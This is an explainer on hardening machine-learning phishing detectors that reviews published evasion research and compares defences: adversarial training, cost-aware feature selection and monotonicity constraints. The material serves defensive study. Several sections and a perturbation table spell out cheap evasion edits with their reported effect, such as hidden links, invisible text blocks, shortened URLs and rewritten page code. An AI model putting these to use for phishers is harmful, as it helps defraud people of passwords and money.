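# Adversarial training, robust feature selection and monotonicity constraints for phishing detectors

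## How phishing detectors work and how they can be hardened

Phishing is fraud in which an attacker sends a message or puts up a web page that seems to come from a bank, an employer or a shop, and the victim hands over a password, a card number or money. A phishing detector is a classifier, a program that labels a web page, URL or email as phishing or legitimate. Browsers and email services run detectors because a list of known phishing addresses contains only those already found, and phishing pages are short-lived. Bawa, Lim and Lu (2025), in *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome*, report that the average malicious site exists for less than ten minutes.

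Developers usually build a phishing detector by collecting thousands of phishing and legitimate pages, turning each into numbers, and fitting a model that separates the two groups. These models do very well on pages like those in the collection, but phishers edit their pages to avoid detection. A perturbation is a change an attacker makes to evade a detector while keeping the fraud working. Hardening a detector means making perturbations less likely to succeed or harder to make. Researchers have tried three main methods: retraining on perturbed examples (adversarial training), relying on features that are hard to change (robust feature selection), and building the model so that added content cannot lower a page's phishing score (monotonicity constraints).

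### From a page to a score

Suppose a phishing page copies the login page of a fictional bank, Northbank. Its address is `northbank.login.secure-check.example/verify/account`. The phisher has registered only the domain, `secure-check.example`. A domain's owner can put any words in front of it and any path after it, so the bank's name in the address doesn't show that the page belongs to the bank. The page's HTML, the source code a browser uses to display it, contains a password field and twenty links. Sixteen of the links go to the bank's real website, because the phisher copied them along with the logo.

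An extraction program measures the page and records the results as a list of numbers called the feature vector. The features commonly fall into three groups. URL features describe the address, such as its length, its digits and the words in it. Page-content features describe the HTML and the visible text. Reputation features come from outside sources, such as registration records that give a domain's age or a ranking of sites by traffic. *An Evasion Attack against ML-based Phishing URL Detectors* (Sabir, Babar and Gaire, 2020) points out that these lookups add delay, which is one reason many detectors do without them.

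For the Northbank page, a small detector might use the seven features below. The weights are invented too. In a real detector, training sets the weights, and a positive weight marks a feature that was more common among the phishing examples.

| Group | Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | Starting value | – | – | −3.0 |
| URL | More than one extra part before the domain | 1 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
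| URL | Hyphen in the domain | 1 | +0.6 | +0.6 |
| Content | Password field | 1 | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Content | Fraction of links leading to other domains | 0.8 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Content | Phrase "branch opening hours" in the text | 0 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Reputation | Domain less than 30 days old | 1 | +1.3 | +1.3 |
| Reputation | Measurable visitor traffic | 0 | −2.0 | 0 |

The contributions add up to z = 2.1. Logistic regression, the model used here, converts this sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which gives 0.89. The detector then compares the score with a threshold, and at a threshold of 0.5 it classifies the page as phishing. Random forests, boosted trees and neural networks replace the weighted sum with a more complicated calculation, but the detector still compares the resulting score with a threshold.

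Lowering the threshold catches more phishing but raises more false alarms. Google's Chrome browser uses two thresholds for people who have switched on Enhanced Protection. *Chrome adds suspicious-site warnings for 1 billion Enhanced Protection users* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a high-confidence verdict still brings up the full-page red warning, while a lower-confidence one has brought up a milder warning since October 2026. Google has not published the cut-offs.

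### What an ordinary test measures

A detector's clean performance consists of its detection rate and false-positive rate on samples that nobody has perturbed to evade it. The detection rate is the share of phishing samples that it labels as phishing. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate samples that it labels as phishing. Neither rate means much alone, since a detector that flags everything has a perfect detection rate.

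Accuracy, the share of all samples labelled correctly, combines results on phishing and legitimate sites, so it can make a detector look better than it is. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, trained four kinds of model on a public collection of 11,055 websites and tested them on a randomly chosen quarter of it. The best, a boosted-tree model, reached 96.5% accuracy and caught 95.3% of the phishing sites. Those figures imply a false-positive rate of about 2.5%, in a collection where 44% of the sites are phishing. If one page in a thousand were phishing, still a high estimate for everyday browsing, the same detector would raise more than twenty false alarms for every phishing page it caught.

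The random split also hides a second problem, which matters more for hardening. The test pages come from the same collection as the training pages, so they date from the same period and often belong to similar campaigns, and their makers were not trying to evade this particular detector. The test therefore measures how well the model classifies pages similar to those it was trained on. A model can also score well by relying on any feature that separates phishing from legitimate pages in the collection, even one that a phisher could easily change.

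Suppose the Northbank phisher finds that his page is blocked. He adds sixty invisible links to pages on his own domain, so sixteen of the page's eighty links lead elsewhere, instead of sixteen of twenty. The fraction drops from 0.8 to 0.2 and its contribution from 1.2 to 0.3. He then writes "branch opening hours" in white letters on the white background, which lowers the sum by another 1.4. The sum is now −0.2 and the score 0.45, so the page passes. It looks the same to the victim and collects the same passwords. A random test split would contain pages like this only if phishers were already making them before data collection ended.

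Another figure, the robust detection rate, measures resistance to such edits. It is the share of phishing samples still detected after a stated attack with a stated budget. The attack budget is the limit the tester sets on the attacker's cost, distance from the original sample or number of queries to the detector. The rate can't be interpreted unless both the attack and the budget are given.

Attack success rate and robust detection rate have different denominators. Suppose a detector catches 95 of 100 phishing pages, and an attack then gets 38 of those 95 past it. The attack's success rate is 40% (38 of 95), but the robust detection rate is 57% (57 of 100), because its denominator includes the five pages that the detector missed from the start. In *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025) similarly note that accuracy under attack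 equals one minus the attack's success rate only when the attack starts from samples that the model originally got right.

### The Chrome filter

The founding case for this research is Chrome's phishing-page filter, which over a billion people had on their computers. Liang, Su and colleagues reverse-engineered it in *Cracking Classifiers for Evasion* (2016). The filter ran on the user's own machine, so they could trace its execution with a debugger and read its weights from memory.

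Google's classifier was a logistic regression like the Northbank example, with 2,130 weighted rules and a threshold of 0.5. Nearly every rule combined between one and four of the 1,009 features. Some of the features Liang and colleagues list also appear in the table above, including extra parts in the hostname, a password field, and the fraction of links leading to other domains. Others were telltale phrases. Google had stored the features only as hashes, which can't simply be reversed, so the researchers hashed long lists of likely words and domain names, looked for matches, and recovered 815 of the features.

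They then ran two attacks on 100 recent phishing pages, and either attack alone got all 100 past the filter. The first inserted features that the filter associated with legitimate pages. It needed only one kind of feature to succeed, with an average of 2.5 URL features, 2.2 features of page structure, or 3.7 phrases. The second attack removed suspicious features, 3.1 on average and never more than five.

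One of the pages imitated the login page of Chase Bank and had a score of 0.9986. Inserting six phrases lowered the score to 0.2784. Disguising four suspicious phrases in the original page instead, for instance by turning a singular into a plural, lowered it to 0.4591. A score of 0.9986 is a narrower safety margin than it appears. It corresponds to a z of about 6.6 before the formula compresses z into a score, and the six inserted phrases lowered z to about −1.0, or by roughly 1.3 per phrase.

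The inserted phrases disguised a page from the browser's filter while keeping it useful and convincing, since text in the background colour is invisible to the victim. Google's engineers had earlier argued that a phisher could not do both, though they were writing about the related classifier on their servers. The researchers knew the filter's weights. An attacker facing a classifier on a remote server has to guess or probe, and the averages above don't measure how long that would take.

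Chrome's detector has changed since then. By 2023 it had a second classifier that examined an image of the page, although Miao, Feng and colleagues found in *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* that the 2016 method still worked against the older logistic-regression stage. In 2025 Google added a language model, which at first ran on the user's device. Rijo reports that Google has since moved those checks to its own servers, where outsiders cannot read them from memory. But the weakness that Liang and colleagues exploited is not limited to Chrome, because any detector that treats benign-looking content as evidence that a page is safe gives attackers a reason to add such content.

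### Changing the numbers or changing the page

Liang and colleagues edited real pages, put them on a web server and opened them in Chrome. This is a problem-space attack, in which the attacker alters the page, URL or email and the features change as a result. A feature-space attack alters the feature values directly, whether or not any real page could produce them. It is far faster to run, and much published work relies on it.

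A feature-space attack can produce values that no real URL could have. It might lower the yes-or-no feature "more than one extra part before the domain" from 1 to 0.4. If the vector also recorded the length of the Northbank URL, 51 characters, and of its hostname, 36, an attack could cut the first number to 30 and leave the second alone. The result would describe a URL shorter than its own hostname. Relations that every real sample must satisfy are called domain constraints. Dyrmishi and colleagues add two simpler requirements: the attack must not alter features that the attacker cannot change, and each altered value must stay within its permitted type and range.

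*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), a paper on Android malware, treats feature-space attacks as a theoretical upper bound on what an attacker can do, because an arbitrary feature vector may not correspond to a working program. For a real edit, it requires that the attacker have the means to make the change, that the program still work and look plausible, and that the change survive the detector's preprocessing.

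The upper bound holds only if the attack is allowed to change every feature value that a real edit would change. Allagan and colleagues also alter features directly, but their attacker can only clean up suspicious values, not insert benign content, so they call it a lower bound. A feature-space result can therefore overstate or understate the danger, depending on which changes the tester allowed.

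### Three defences and what each assumes

Adversarial training adds perturbed examples to the training data under their true label. For Northbank, the developer would copy known phishing pages, add hidden links and stray benign phrases, label the copies as phishing and train again. The phrase "branch opening hours" would then appear in both phishing and legitimate pages, and its weight of −1.4 would shrink towards zero. The developer can make the copies before training or keep making new ones against the current model during training. Both methods depend on the developer being able to sample the changes an attacker will make. For example, training on hidden links gives no obvious protection against look-alike letters in the address.

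Robust feature selection favours features that are hard for an attacker to change. A phisher can change a surface feature, such as the links on a page, within hours or days. Changing an infrastructure feature, such as domain age or traffic rank, takes weeks or requires the cooperation of outside parties. Allagan and colleagues assign a cost of one unit to a change that takes up to a day and four units to one that needs several weeks. They count the site's security certificate as a surface feature because anyone can get one free. The minimal evasion cost is the lowest total cost of the changes that turn a detected phishing sample into a missed one. Defenders try to raise it by dropping features that are easy to change. The defence depends on there being features that are hard to change and on attackers having no shortcut to them. A phisher who breaks into a ten-year-old website gets its age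 and traffic immediately. Honest new businesses also have young domains and few visitors, so a detector that relies on these features can mistake them for phishing sites.

Monotonicity constraints restrict the model itself so that its phishing score can never fall when chosen features increase. In a logistic regression, this means those features have no negative weights, so the hidden phrase on the Northbank page would not lower its score. The drawback is that the developer can no longer treat benign content as evidence that a page is legitimate. The constraints also assume that attackers mostly add content. This assumption is fairly natural in malware research because, as Herzog and colleagues explain, deleting code may break the program the attacker wants to run. Phishers can alter existing content more freely, and the pages that slipped past Chrome's filter after a few words changed from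 singular to plural had gained no benign content. The protection also depends heavily on how the developer defines the features. The fraction of links leading to other domains has a positive weight and so satisfies the constraint, yet the sixty added links lowered it. A count of links to other domains would have stayed at sixteen.

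## Listing the changes a phisher can make

Hardening a detector starts with a list of perturbations. Developers need edits to train on if they plan to retrain, need to know which features the edits change if they plan to drop weak ones, and need to know whether attackers mostly raise or lower feature values if they plan to use a monotonic classifier. For each perturbation, the list should record what the phisher edits, which features change and in which direction, whether the page still works and looks right, and how much effort or money the edit takes.

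The entry for the sixty hidden links on the Northbank page would record an invisible HTML edit that takes minutes and lowers the fraction of links leading to other domains, but not their number. The effect on the features is hard to predict because it depends on how the extraction program computes them. The reliable way to find out is to edit some real pages and extract their features again.

### Where an attacker can interfere

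*SpacePhish* (Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan, 2022) maps the points between a webpage and the detector's verdict where an attacker could introduce a perturbation, and calls this map the evasion space. Phishers control their own pages and URLs, so they can edit these easily. Tampering with the feature extraction program requires write access to the detector, which an attacker might get by compromising the device it runs on. The attacker could then have a 40-character URL recorded as 20 characters long. Tampering with the model's input requires deeper access, but it bypasses any check for inconsistent values, so the attacker could record a URL length of zero.

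Apruzzese and colleagues argue that many older feature-space experiments are still relevant, since an attacker who can write directly into the detector can use a feature vector that no real page could produce. They are right, but few phishers would go to the trouble, because they send cheap pages to many people and expect most attempts to fail, and a blocklist may catch the page soon anyway. An attacker with that much control might also simply change the verdict. For most detectors, the list should therefore concentrate on edits to the page and its address.

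### One edit can move many features

The *SpacePhish* detectors use 57 features, 35 describing the URL and its domain and 22 describing the HTML. Each ranges from −1, typical of legitimate pages, to +1, typical of phishing. In *Multi-SpacePhish*, a 2024 extension of the study, Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti worked out how using a link-shortening service would change these features. They expected 20 of them to become −1. URL length is an obvious one. Domain age and popularity are also among them, because a detector that doesn't follow the redirect looks up the shortening service's domain instead of the phisher's. A phisher can therefore change in a minute a feature that would normally take weeks to change.

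They expected another eleven features to end up at +1. One records whether the address uses a shortening service. Several others compare the page's contents with its domain, and once the address is shortened, the phisher's own images and links appear to come from a different domain. In the tests, shortening the address sometimes helped the defender. A random forest that used only URL features caught 56% of the test pages from one collection before shortening and about 84% after.

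Adding hidden links can also make a phishing page easier to detect. On another collection, it lowered a neural network's detection rate from 86% to 61% but raised a logistic regression's from 80% to 95%. Both models used the same features, all taken from the HTML. One of these measures how many of a page's links lead nowhere, as the added links did, which probably explains the increase.

Editing the address can also change features computed from the page. For example, one HTML feature checks whether the page's title contains the domain name. When Yuan and colleagues misspelt the domains, the detection rate of an HTML-only random forest fell from 90% to about 74%.

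The size of an edit matters as well as its direction. *Raze to the Ground* (Montaruli, Demetrio and colleagues, 2023) examines how the code computes all 22 HTML features and finds that many reduce a measurement to two or three values. For example, the share of links, images and videos that come from other domains becomes −1 below 0.15, +1 above 0.30 and 0 in between. If we count only links, the Northbank page's share fell from 0.8 to 0.2 when the phisher added sixty, so this feature would drop from +1 to 0. Adding twenty would have lowered the share to 0.4 and left the feature at +1.

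### Cheap page edits against direct feature edits

Apruzzese and colleagues compared realistic edits with feature-space attacks on 18 detectors, trained on two collections of pages. The δPhish collection has 5,511 legitimate and 1,012 phishing pages, and they drew 2,000 of each kind from the Zenodo collection. They trained a logistic regression, a random forest and a neural network on each collection, using the URL features, the HTML features or both. They then perturbed 100 phishing pages that the best detector had caught, and repeated the experiment over 50 random splits of the data.

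The low-effort attacker knows roughly what phishing detectors measure but cannot query them. This attacker shortens the URL, disguises the balance of internal and external links in the HTML, or does both. On the δPhish dataset, making both changes cut the detection rate of the logistic regression with all features from 86% to 36%. The rates for the random forest and the neural network fell from nearly 95% to about 80%. On the Zenodo dataset, the random forest's detection rate did not fall by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.22).

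Editing the features directly did far more damage in some cases. The strongest attack on the HTML features set 20 of the 22 to −1, and every HTML-only detector trained on δPhish then missed all the pages. The low-effort HTML edit had lowered the random forest's detection rate by only about 10%. Someone who tested only feature-space attacks would have concluded that this detector was useless against evasion, even though the edit a phisher was most likely to try got few pages through. On Zenodo, the same 20 changes had little effect on the random forest and neural network that used all features, because those models relied mostly on the URL.

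A feature-space attack can be more realistic if the tester first works out how a real edit would change the features. Apruzzese and colleagues tried this, changing only the features they expected a page edit to affect. Against the δPhish random forests that read the HTML, this attack did about as much damage as a well-informed edit to the page itself. In other cases, their predictions were inaccurate.

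Edits that take little effort can greatly reduce detection, but the 2022 experiments tried very few of them. Yuan and colleagues added 24 new HTML edits. One of these, inserting a large hidden block of content, cut the detection rate of the δPhish random forest with all features from 94.5% to 3.7%. A phisher can make this edit without having access to the detector or querying it.

The effect varied greatly between edits. Yuan and colleagues report results for ten invisible edits against the HTML-only random forest on Zenodo, which caught 90% of the unedited pages. Two of the edits lowered the detection rate to 3% or less, four lowered it to between 64% and 84%, three left it unchanged, and one raised it to 94%. When the random forest also used the URL features, none of the ten edits lowered the rate below 96%.

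The results differ between the collections because the δPhish model had to rely on the HTML, which the attacker was editing. On ordinary test data, a random forest using only URL features caught 98% of the phishing in Zenodo but 45% in δPhish. A developer therefore can't assume that an edit will have the same effect on their own data as it had on someone else's.

*Multi-SpacePhish* reports that the detection rate fell from 95% to zero when the attacker edited the page and tampered with the extraction program at the same time. But the hidden block alone reduced the detection rate of the HTML-only random forest on δPhish from about 95% to zero, so tampering with the extraction program gave the attacker no further advantage against that detector.

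Yuan and colleagues also added the hidden block to ten pages and tested them on eight HTML-reading detectors from a security competition. Two detectors' average phishing scores fell from about 0.9 to 0.02. Two others' scores fell to about 0.5, and the remaining four detectors' scores barely changed.

### Using the detector's answers to choose edits

The attackers described so far choose their edits without feedback from the detector. Montaruli and colleagues let the attacker submit a page, read the detector's score and adjust the page. They also provided 14 new HTML manipulations designed to leave the page looking and working exactly as before. Broadly, these either add material that the browser doesn't display or express existing content in different code. Together they target every HTML feature in *SpacePhish*, including those for links, forms, hidden elements, the title, the copyright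 notice and the site's icon.

Many of those features are easy to evade because they match particular strings in the code, and HTML usually offers another way to write the same thing. A feature that appears to measure what a page does may therefore measure only how its author wrote it.

A search program then combined the manipulations, guided by the detector's score. With 30 queries per page, it could completely evade the *SpacePhish* detectors. The attack needs few queries, but the attacker has to see the score. A detector that only shows or withholds a warning would give the attacker less information.

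An attack that aims only to lower the score may make unnecessary edits. A greedy search makes whichever edit lowers the score most at each step, and can stop making progress when no single edit helps. *Adversarial attacks on phishing webpage detectors via heuristic search techniques* (Lo Re, Morana and Rizzo, University of Palermo, April 2026) tests three alternatives for finding shorter sequences of edits. Beam search keeps several partly edited pages at each step. Simulated annealing sometimes accepts an edit that raises the score, in case later edits can then lower it further. Monte Carlo tree search explores many sequences and returns most often to the promising ones.

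These methods cut the average detection rate from 80% to 5% on Zenodo and from 82% to 3% on δPhish, with up to 70% fewer manipulations than competing attacks. The feature values of the edited pages also stayed closer to those of the originals. Testing each edit on its own is therefore not enough. Two edits that each leave a feature just short of a threshold might cross it together, so the list should include combinations. Test results should also include the number of edits allowed.

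### Ruling out pages that cannot exist

A tester who works directly on feature vectors also needs domain constraints to rule out impossible samples. Hannousse and Yahiouche's phishing-URL dataset, for example, has 63 features, and robustness tests on it use 14 constraints. One requires that a hostname be no longer than the URL containing it.

In *CaFA*, Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2024) wrote five constraints by hand for a different phishing dataset. One is that the number of digits in a URL must be smaller than the URL's length. Another is that the share of links that are empty or lead back to the same page, plus the share that lead to other sites, cannot exceed 1. An attack that ignores this rule can produce feature values for a page where all the links are empty and 20% lead to other sites. Each value is within its permitted range, but no HTML page could have both.

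Writing such rules by hand takes time, so *CaFA* extracts them from data. A program searches for combinations of conditions that real samples almost never meet together, and Ben-Tov and colleagues kept the 5,000 highest-ranked rules. A standard attack, which nudges all the features in the direction that increases the model's error, fooled their neural network on 100% of the phishing dataset's test samples, but only 0.3% of the altered samples satisfied the rules. *CaFA*'s own attack keeps each feature within its valid type and range, then repairs any broken rules. In its better version, 67% of the altered samples both fooled the model and satisfied the rules.

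The rules are imperfect, since about 5% of the unaltered test samples also break them, so the 0.3% is not an exact measure of how many altered samples could exist as pages. Still, about 95% of the unaltered samples follow the rules. An attack success rate of 100% is weak evidence that real phishing pages could evade the detector when almost none of the successful samples look like real data.

Ben-Tov and colleagues also checked whether they could make *CaFA*'s feature changes on real pages. They took 11 recent phishing pages from PhishTank, a public archive, and tried to edit each page and its URL by hand to match the altered feature vector. The best versions of the attack got six of the 11 pages (about 55%) past the detector. One page needed a URL that was one character longer and had one fewer digit, plus a small addition to the HTML that the victim could not see. The edited page still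 worked and looked identical.

In this trial, the automatically extracted rules worked no better than changing as few features as possible. They captured crude relations, such as the limit on digits, but missed subtler ones between features that measure different shares of links, so a sample repaired to fit the rules could still have feature values that no real page could have. Eleven pages are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the attacker knew the model's internals. Still, the trial suggests that a developer who knows how the features are computed should write the important constraints by hand.

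### What the victim notices

A change that deters the victim is useless to the phisher, even if it fools the detector. Yuan and colleagues sort their HTML edits into invisible ones, subtle ones that a careful viewer could spot, and plainly visible ones. The strongest invisible edit was the hidden block. The strongest subtle edit, a row of small images at the bottom of the page, cut the detection rate of an HTML-only logistic regression on δPhish from 78% to 47%. The strongest visible edit, a new text colour, had little effect on most detectors.

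The phisher therefore didn't have to give up secrecy to succeed, partly because these detectors use HTML features. A new text colour changes little in those features but would change a screenshot, so a detector that analyses images could respond quite differently.

*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan et al., 2024) reports two user studies with 470 participants in total. The studies included pages perturbed by the researchers and real pages that had evaded a commercial detector. Most perturbed pages deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages, but participants noticed added typos significantly more often. They tended to overlook a replaced background, although it changes far more of the screen.

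A limit on the number of altered pixels would therefore be a poor measure of what a victim will tolerate, because it would allow the typo and might forbid the new background. An attack can also succeed despite a visible change since, as Yuan and colleagues point out, phishing works on people who are distracted.

### A working list

The table groups the edits into eight perturbation families. The costs are rough estimates and assume the phisher already has a working page. The feature changes need checking against the specific detector.

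| Perturbation family | Features that move | Does the page still work and look right? | Cost to the phisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden links | Share of links to other domains falls; their number stays the same; share of links leading nowhere may rise | Yes, with no visible difference | Minutes; the same code works on many pages |
| Hidden text or blocks | Phrases typical of legitimate pages increase; counts and ratios of page elements may shift either way | Yes, with no visible difference | Minutes |
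| Rewritten page code | Matches for suspicious code patterns fall, unless the detector reads the page after the browser has processed it | Yes, if done correctly | Minutes to hours |
| Shortened address | URL length falls; domain age and popularity rise if the detector doesn't follow the redirect; the shortening-service feature switches on | Yes, but the victim may see an unfamiliar short link | Minutes |
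| Altered domain name | Brand words in the URL change or disappear; features comparing the page with its domain may move either way | Yes, but a careful victim may spot a misspelling | A new registration, with domain age back at zero |
| Altered wording | Suspicious phrases decrease | It works, but people notice typos | Minutes |
| Altered appearance | Screenshot features change; most HTML features stay put, though added images can lower the share of content from other domains | It works, and people often overlook a new background | Minutes |
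| Use of an established domain | Domain age and traffic rise | Yes, but the address may belong to an unrelated site | A break-in, or weeks of waiting for a new domain to age |

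## Choosing features by what they cost to change

Developers often drop features to make a classifier faster or more accurate, but if they ignore attackers, they can also make it easier to evade. A spam filter that checks 100 words may do as well on ordinary mail as one that checks 500, but a spammer has fewer words to disguise. It is safer to judge each set of features by both how well it separates phishing from legitimate samples and how much an attacker must change to get past it.

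### Trading accuracy against distance

Zhang, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks*, turned this idea into a search procedure. It looks for the set of m features, written θ, with the highest value of

G(θ) + λS(θ)

G is the classifier's accuracy on ordinary data. S is its hardness of evasion, which is the smallest number of changes that gets a malicious sample past the classifier, averaged over the malicious samples. λ is the weight given to S. Since S is a count and G a fraction, the procedure divides S by its largest value among the feature sets compared.

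Suppose λ is 0.5 and two feature sets remain. One gives 97% accuracy and takes three changes to evade, while the other gives 96% and takes six. Their scores are 0.97 + 0.5 × 3/6 = 1.22 and 0.96 + 0.5 × 6/6 = 1.46, so the procedure picks the second. In this example, doubling the number of changes an attacker must make counts as much as 25 percentage points of accuracy, so developers need to choose λ with care. Zhang and colleagues tried three values for spam and chose 0.5 because they wanted detection of unaltered spam to fall by no more than 1%.

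There are too many possible feature sets to try them all. Forward selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that raises the score most. Backward elimination starts with all of them and repeatedly drops the one whose removal lowers the score least. For every candidate set, the program trains a classifier, measures its accuracy and simulates an attack on it. Choosing 100 features from 500 by forward selection means comparing 45,050 sets. A developer can do this before deployment, so the time may not matter much, but a search that adds or removes one feature at a time can miss features that are only useful together.

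Zhang and colleagues tested forward selection on the TREC 2007 collection of 25,220 legitimate emails and 50,199 spam emails. Each feature recorded whether a word appeared in an email. They cut the vocabulary from more than 20,000 words to 500 using ordinary methods, then compared feature sets chosen for accuracy alone with sets chosen for both accuracy and security. The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which adds up weighted features much as logistic regression does.

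At a 1% false-positive rate, the two methods did not differ significantly on unaltered spam. When the attacker changed words, filters using the security-aware sets caught significantly more spam, whether the sets contained 100, 200, 300 or 400 words. This was also true when the attacker had to practise on a substitute classifier trained on only 500 emails. But an attacker who knew which words the filter checked could still get a spam email past it almost every time by changing 20 words.

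In a second test, on malicious PDF files, the attacker could add objects to a file but not remove them. The security-aware search again did better in most cases, although few of the differences were statistically significant when the attacker knew the classifier fully. It mainly chose features with higher values in malicious files than in legitimate ones, so an attacker who could only raise those values had trouble imitating a legitimate file. The result depends on the attacker being unable to remove objects, whereas phishers can remove or rewrite much of what is on a page.

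### Why even weights are not enough

Simulating an attack on every candidate set is slow, so a measure that needs only the finished classifier would be convenient. Earlier researchers had proposed weight evenness for linear classifiers. They reasoned that if a few features carry most of the weight, an attacker needs to change only those few. To calculate it, sort the d weights by size, ignoring their signs, and let C₁ be the largest weight's share of the total, C₂ the share of the two largest, and so on. Weight evenness is then

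E = 2/(d − 1) × [d − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_d)]

The measure E equals 1 when all the weights are the same size and 0 when only one feature has a nonzero weight. For weights of 3, 2 and 2, the cumulative shares are 3/7, 5/7 and 1, which gives E = 0.86.

Zhang and colleagues trained 200 linear classifiers, each on 200 different samples, and compared how evenly each one's weights were spread with how hard it was to evade. They found almost no correlation. They suggest that the evenness measure fails because it depends only on the weights, and not on how far the malicious samples lie from the decision boundary or which features an attacker could usefully change in them.

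Their own measure also has a limitation, because when applied to spam it counts every changed word equally. That is reasonable for words but not for a phishing page, where one feature takes minutes to change and another takes months. The general method allows any measure of distance, so a developer can use how hard each feature is to change instead of the count.

### Putting a price on each change

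Allagan and colleagues did this in March 2026 for the 11,055 websites on which they trained their four models. Each site has 30 features, and each feature is −1 if it looks like phishing, 0 if it is doubtful and +1 if it looks legitimate. This is the reverse of the coding in the *SpacePhish* detectors. The attacker may only raise values, one feature at a time, and the total cost is the sum of the costs of the changes.

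| Feature group | Examples | Cost per step | Under the strict schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | Link anchors, form handler, certificate, hyphen in the domain | 1 | Unchanged |
| Intermediate | Length of domain registration, presence in Google's index | 3 | Unchanged |
| Infrastructure | Domain age, DNS record, traffic, PageRank | 4 | From −1 to 0 costs 4; reaching +1 is impossible |

Going from −1 to +1 counts as two steps. The units stand for time and effort, not money. Allagan and colleagues based the scale on earlier measurements in which half of phishing campaigns ended within 21 hours and 95% within 72 hours. A change that takes weeks is therefore of little use to most campaigns, and the strict schedule rules out the largest of these changes.

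*Detecting Phishing Attacks by Machine Learning* (Rachmani, 2023) defines the link-anchor feature as −1 when more than 67% of a page's links lead to other domains or nowhere, 0 between 31% and 67%, and +1 below that. The Northbank page, with sixteen of twenty links leading elsewhere, would start at −1. Adding four hidden links to the phisher's own domain would raise it to 0, and adding 32 would raise it to +1. The schedule's costs are a rough ranking of effort. It assigns one unit to the four links and two to the 32, although a phisher could add either number in minutes.

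### A three-feature example

To illustrate minimal evasion cost, suppose a detector uses three features: the certificate (weight 3), link anchors (weight 2) and domain age (weight 2). It accepts a page as legitimate if the weighted sum is at least 0. A phishing page with a value of −1 on all three features has a sum of −7. Each one-step change has a cost of 1 for the certificate or anchors and 4 for domain age.

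Uniform-cost search finds the lowest-cost evasion by trying altered versions of the page in order of cost. With one unit, the best the phisher can do is raise the certificate to 0, for a sum of −4. With two units, raising the certificate to +1 gives −1, still not enough. With three, the phisher can also raise the anchors to 0, for a sum of +1, and the page passes. Since the search has already tried every lower-cost alteration, the minimal evasion cost is 3.

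| Features kept | Starting sum | Cheapest evasion | Minimal evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | −7 | Certificate to +1, anchors to 0 | 3 |
| Anchors and domain age | −4 | Anchors to +1 | 2 |
| Domain age only | −2 | Domain age to 0 | 4 |

Dropping only the certificate feature makes the detector easier to evade. The certificate is easy for a phisher to fix, but removing it also removes a strong signal against the page, so fixing the anchors is now enough to evade detection. The evasion cost rises only when both surface features are dropped. Weight evenness is misleading here because it rises from 0.86 to 1 when the certificate is dropped, while the evasion cost falls from 3 to 2.

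The example keeps the remaining weights fixed, but a real developer would retrain the model, which would change them. Using domain age alone would make the detector harder to evade, but it would also cause many false alarms on new websites.

### What the four models depended on

Allagan and colleagues ran this search on 300 phishing sites that all four of their models (logistic regression, a random forest and two kinds of boosted trees) had caught. They gave the attacker a budget of 18 units. With all 30 features, the median minimal evasion cost was 2 units for every model, which is the cost of changing a single surface feature from −1 to +1. Every site could evade detection within the budget. XGBoost, one of the boosted-tree models, was the most accurate at 96.5%, against 92.7% for logistic regression, but its median evasion cost was no higher.

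The survival rate S(B) is the share of detected phishing sites whose minimal evasion cost exceeds a budget B. For the three models with reported figures, 22% to 28% of detected sites survived a budget of 2, and 2% to 3% survived a budget of 4. The robust detection rate is the survival rate multiplied by the original detection rate.

The search assumes that the attacker finds the lowest-cost route, which could take many queries to the detector. But a simple greedy attacker limited to 50 queries did nearly as well. At a budget of 2, limiting the queries raised the survival rate by at most 8 percentage points.

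Allagan and colleagues also recorded which features the lowest-cost evasions changed. Their concentration index, the share of all edits that fall on the three most edited features, was 96% for logistic regression, 89% for one boosted-tree model, 84% for the random forest and 82% for XGBoost. In the boosted-tree model with the 89% index, the three features were the link anchors, the certificate and the form handler, which records where a form sends what the victim types.

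Ordinary feature selection would not have removed these three features, because it scores features on accuracy and ignores how easy they are to change. Rachmani ran an accuracy-driven forward search on the same collection with nine kinds of model, and all nine searches kept all three. This is not surprising, since the searches kept between 23 and 28 of the 30 features and these three are good predictors.

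### Removing some of the cheap features

Allagan and colleagues then retrained their models on smaller feature sets. One had eight features, mostly about infrastructure, but kept the certificate feature. Another had seven, all describing how the page and its address are presented. The table gives the results for XGBoost.

| Feature set | Cost schedule | Accuracy | Median cost among sites that could evade | Sites with no evasion |
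|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Base | 96.5% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | Base | 90.4% | 2 | 0% |
| Eight, mostly infrastructure | Strict | 90.4% | 2 | 19% |
| Seven, presentation only | Base | 86.9% | 1 | 0% |

Moving to eight features nearly tripled the error rate, from 3.5% to 9.6%, and did not raise the median cost of evasion under the base schedule. Almost all of the cheapest evasions now began with changing the certificate. The error rate doesn't show how many of the extra errors were legitimate sites flagged as phishing, which a browser maker would need to know before adopting the eight-feature model.

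The eight-feature set did better under the strict schedule, where 17% to 19% of sites had no possible evasion against the random forest and the two boosted-tree models. Every site could still evade logistic regression. The sites that stayed caught already had a certificate value of +1, so the phisher had no low-cost improvement left there. For the rest, the median cost was still 2. Most of the gain therefore comes from assuming that no phisher can get a fully legitimate value on an infrastructure feature.

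Allagan and colleagues recommend removing or disabling all the low-cost changes, even at some loss of accuracy. But each of their six feature sets keeps at least one feature that an attacker can change for one or two units of cost. The three-feature example suggests that evasion would cost more without such features, but the experiments don't measure how much more, or how many legitimate sites such a detector would flag.

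### Does the cost floor bind every classifier?

Allagan and colleagues conclude that the cost of changing features limits robustness more than the choice of model does. They support this with a proposition about a cost floor. Let c be the lowest cost of any possible change. If a share α of detected phishing sites can evade a classifier with one change of cost c, then at least a share α have a minimal evasion cost of at most c. If α is at least one half, the median minimal evasion cost is also at most c.

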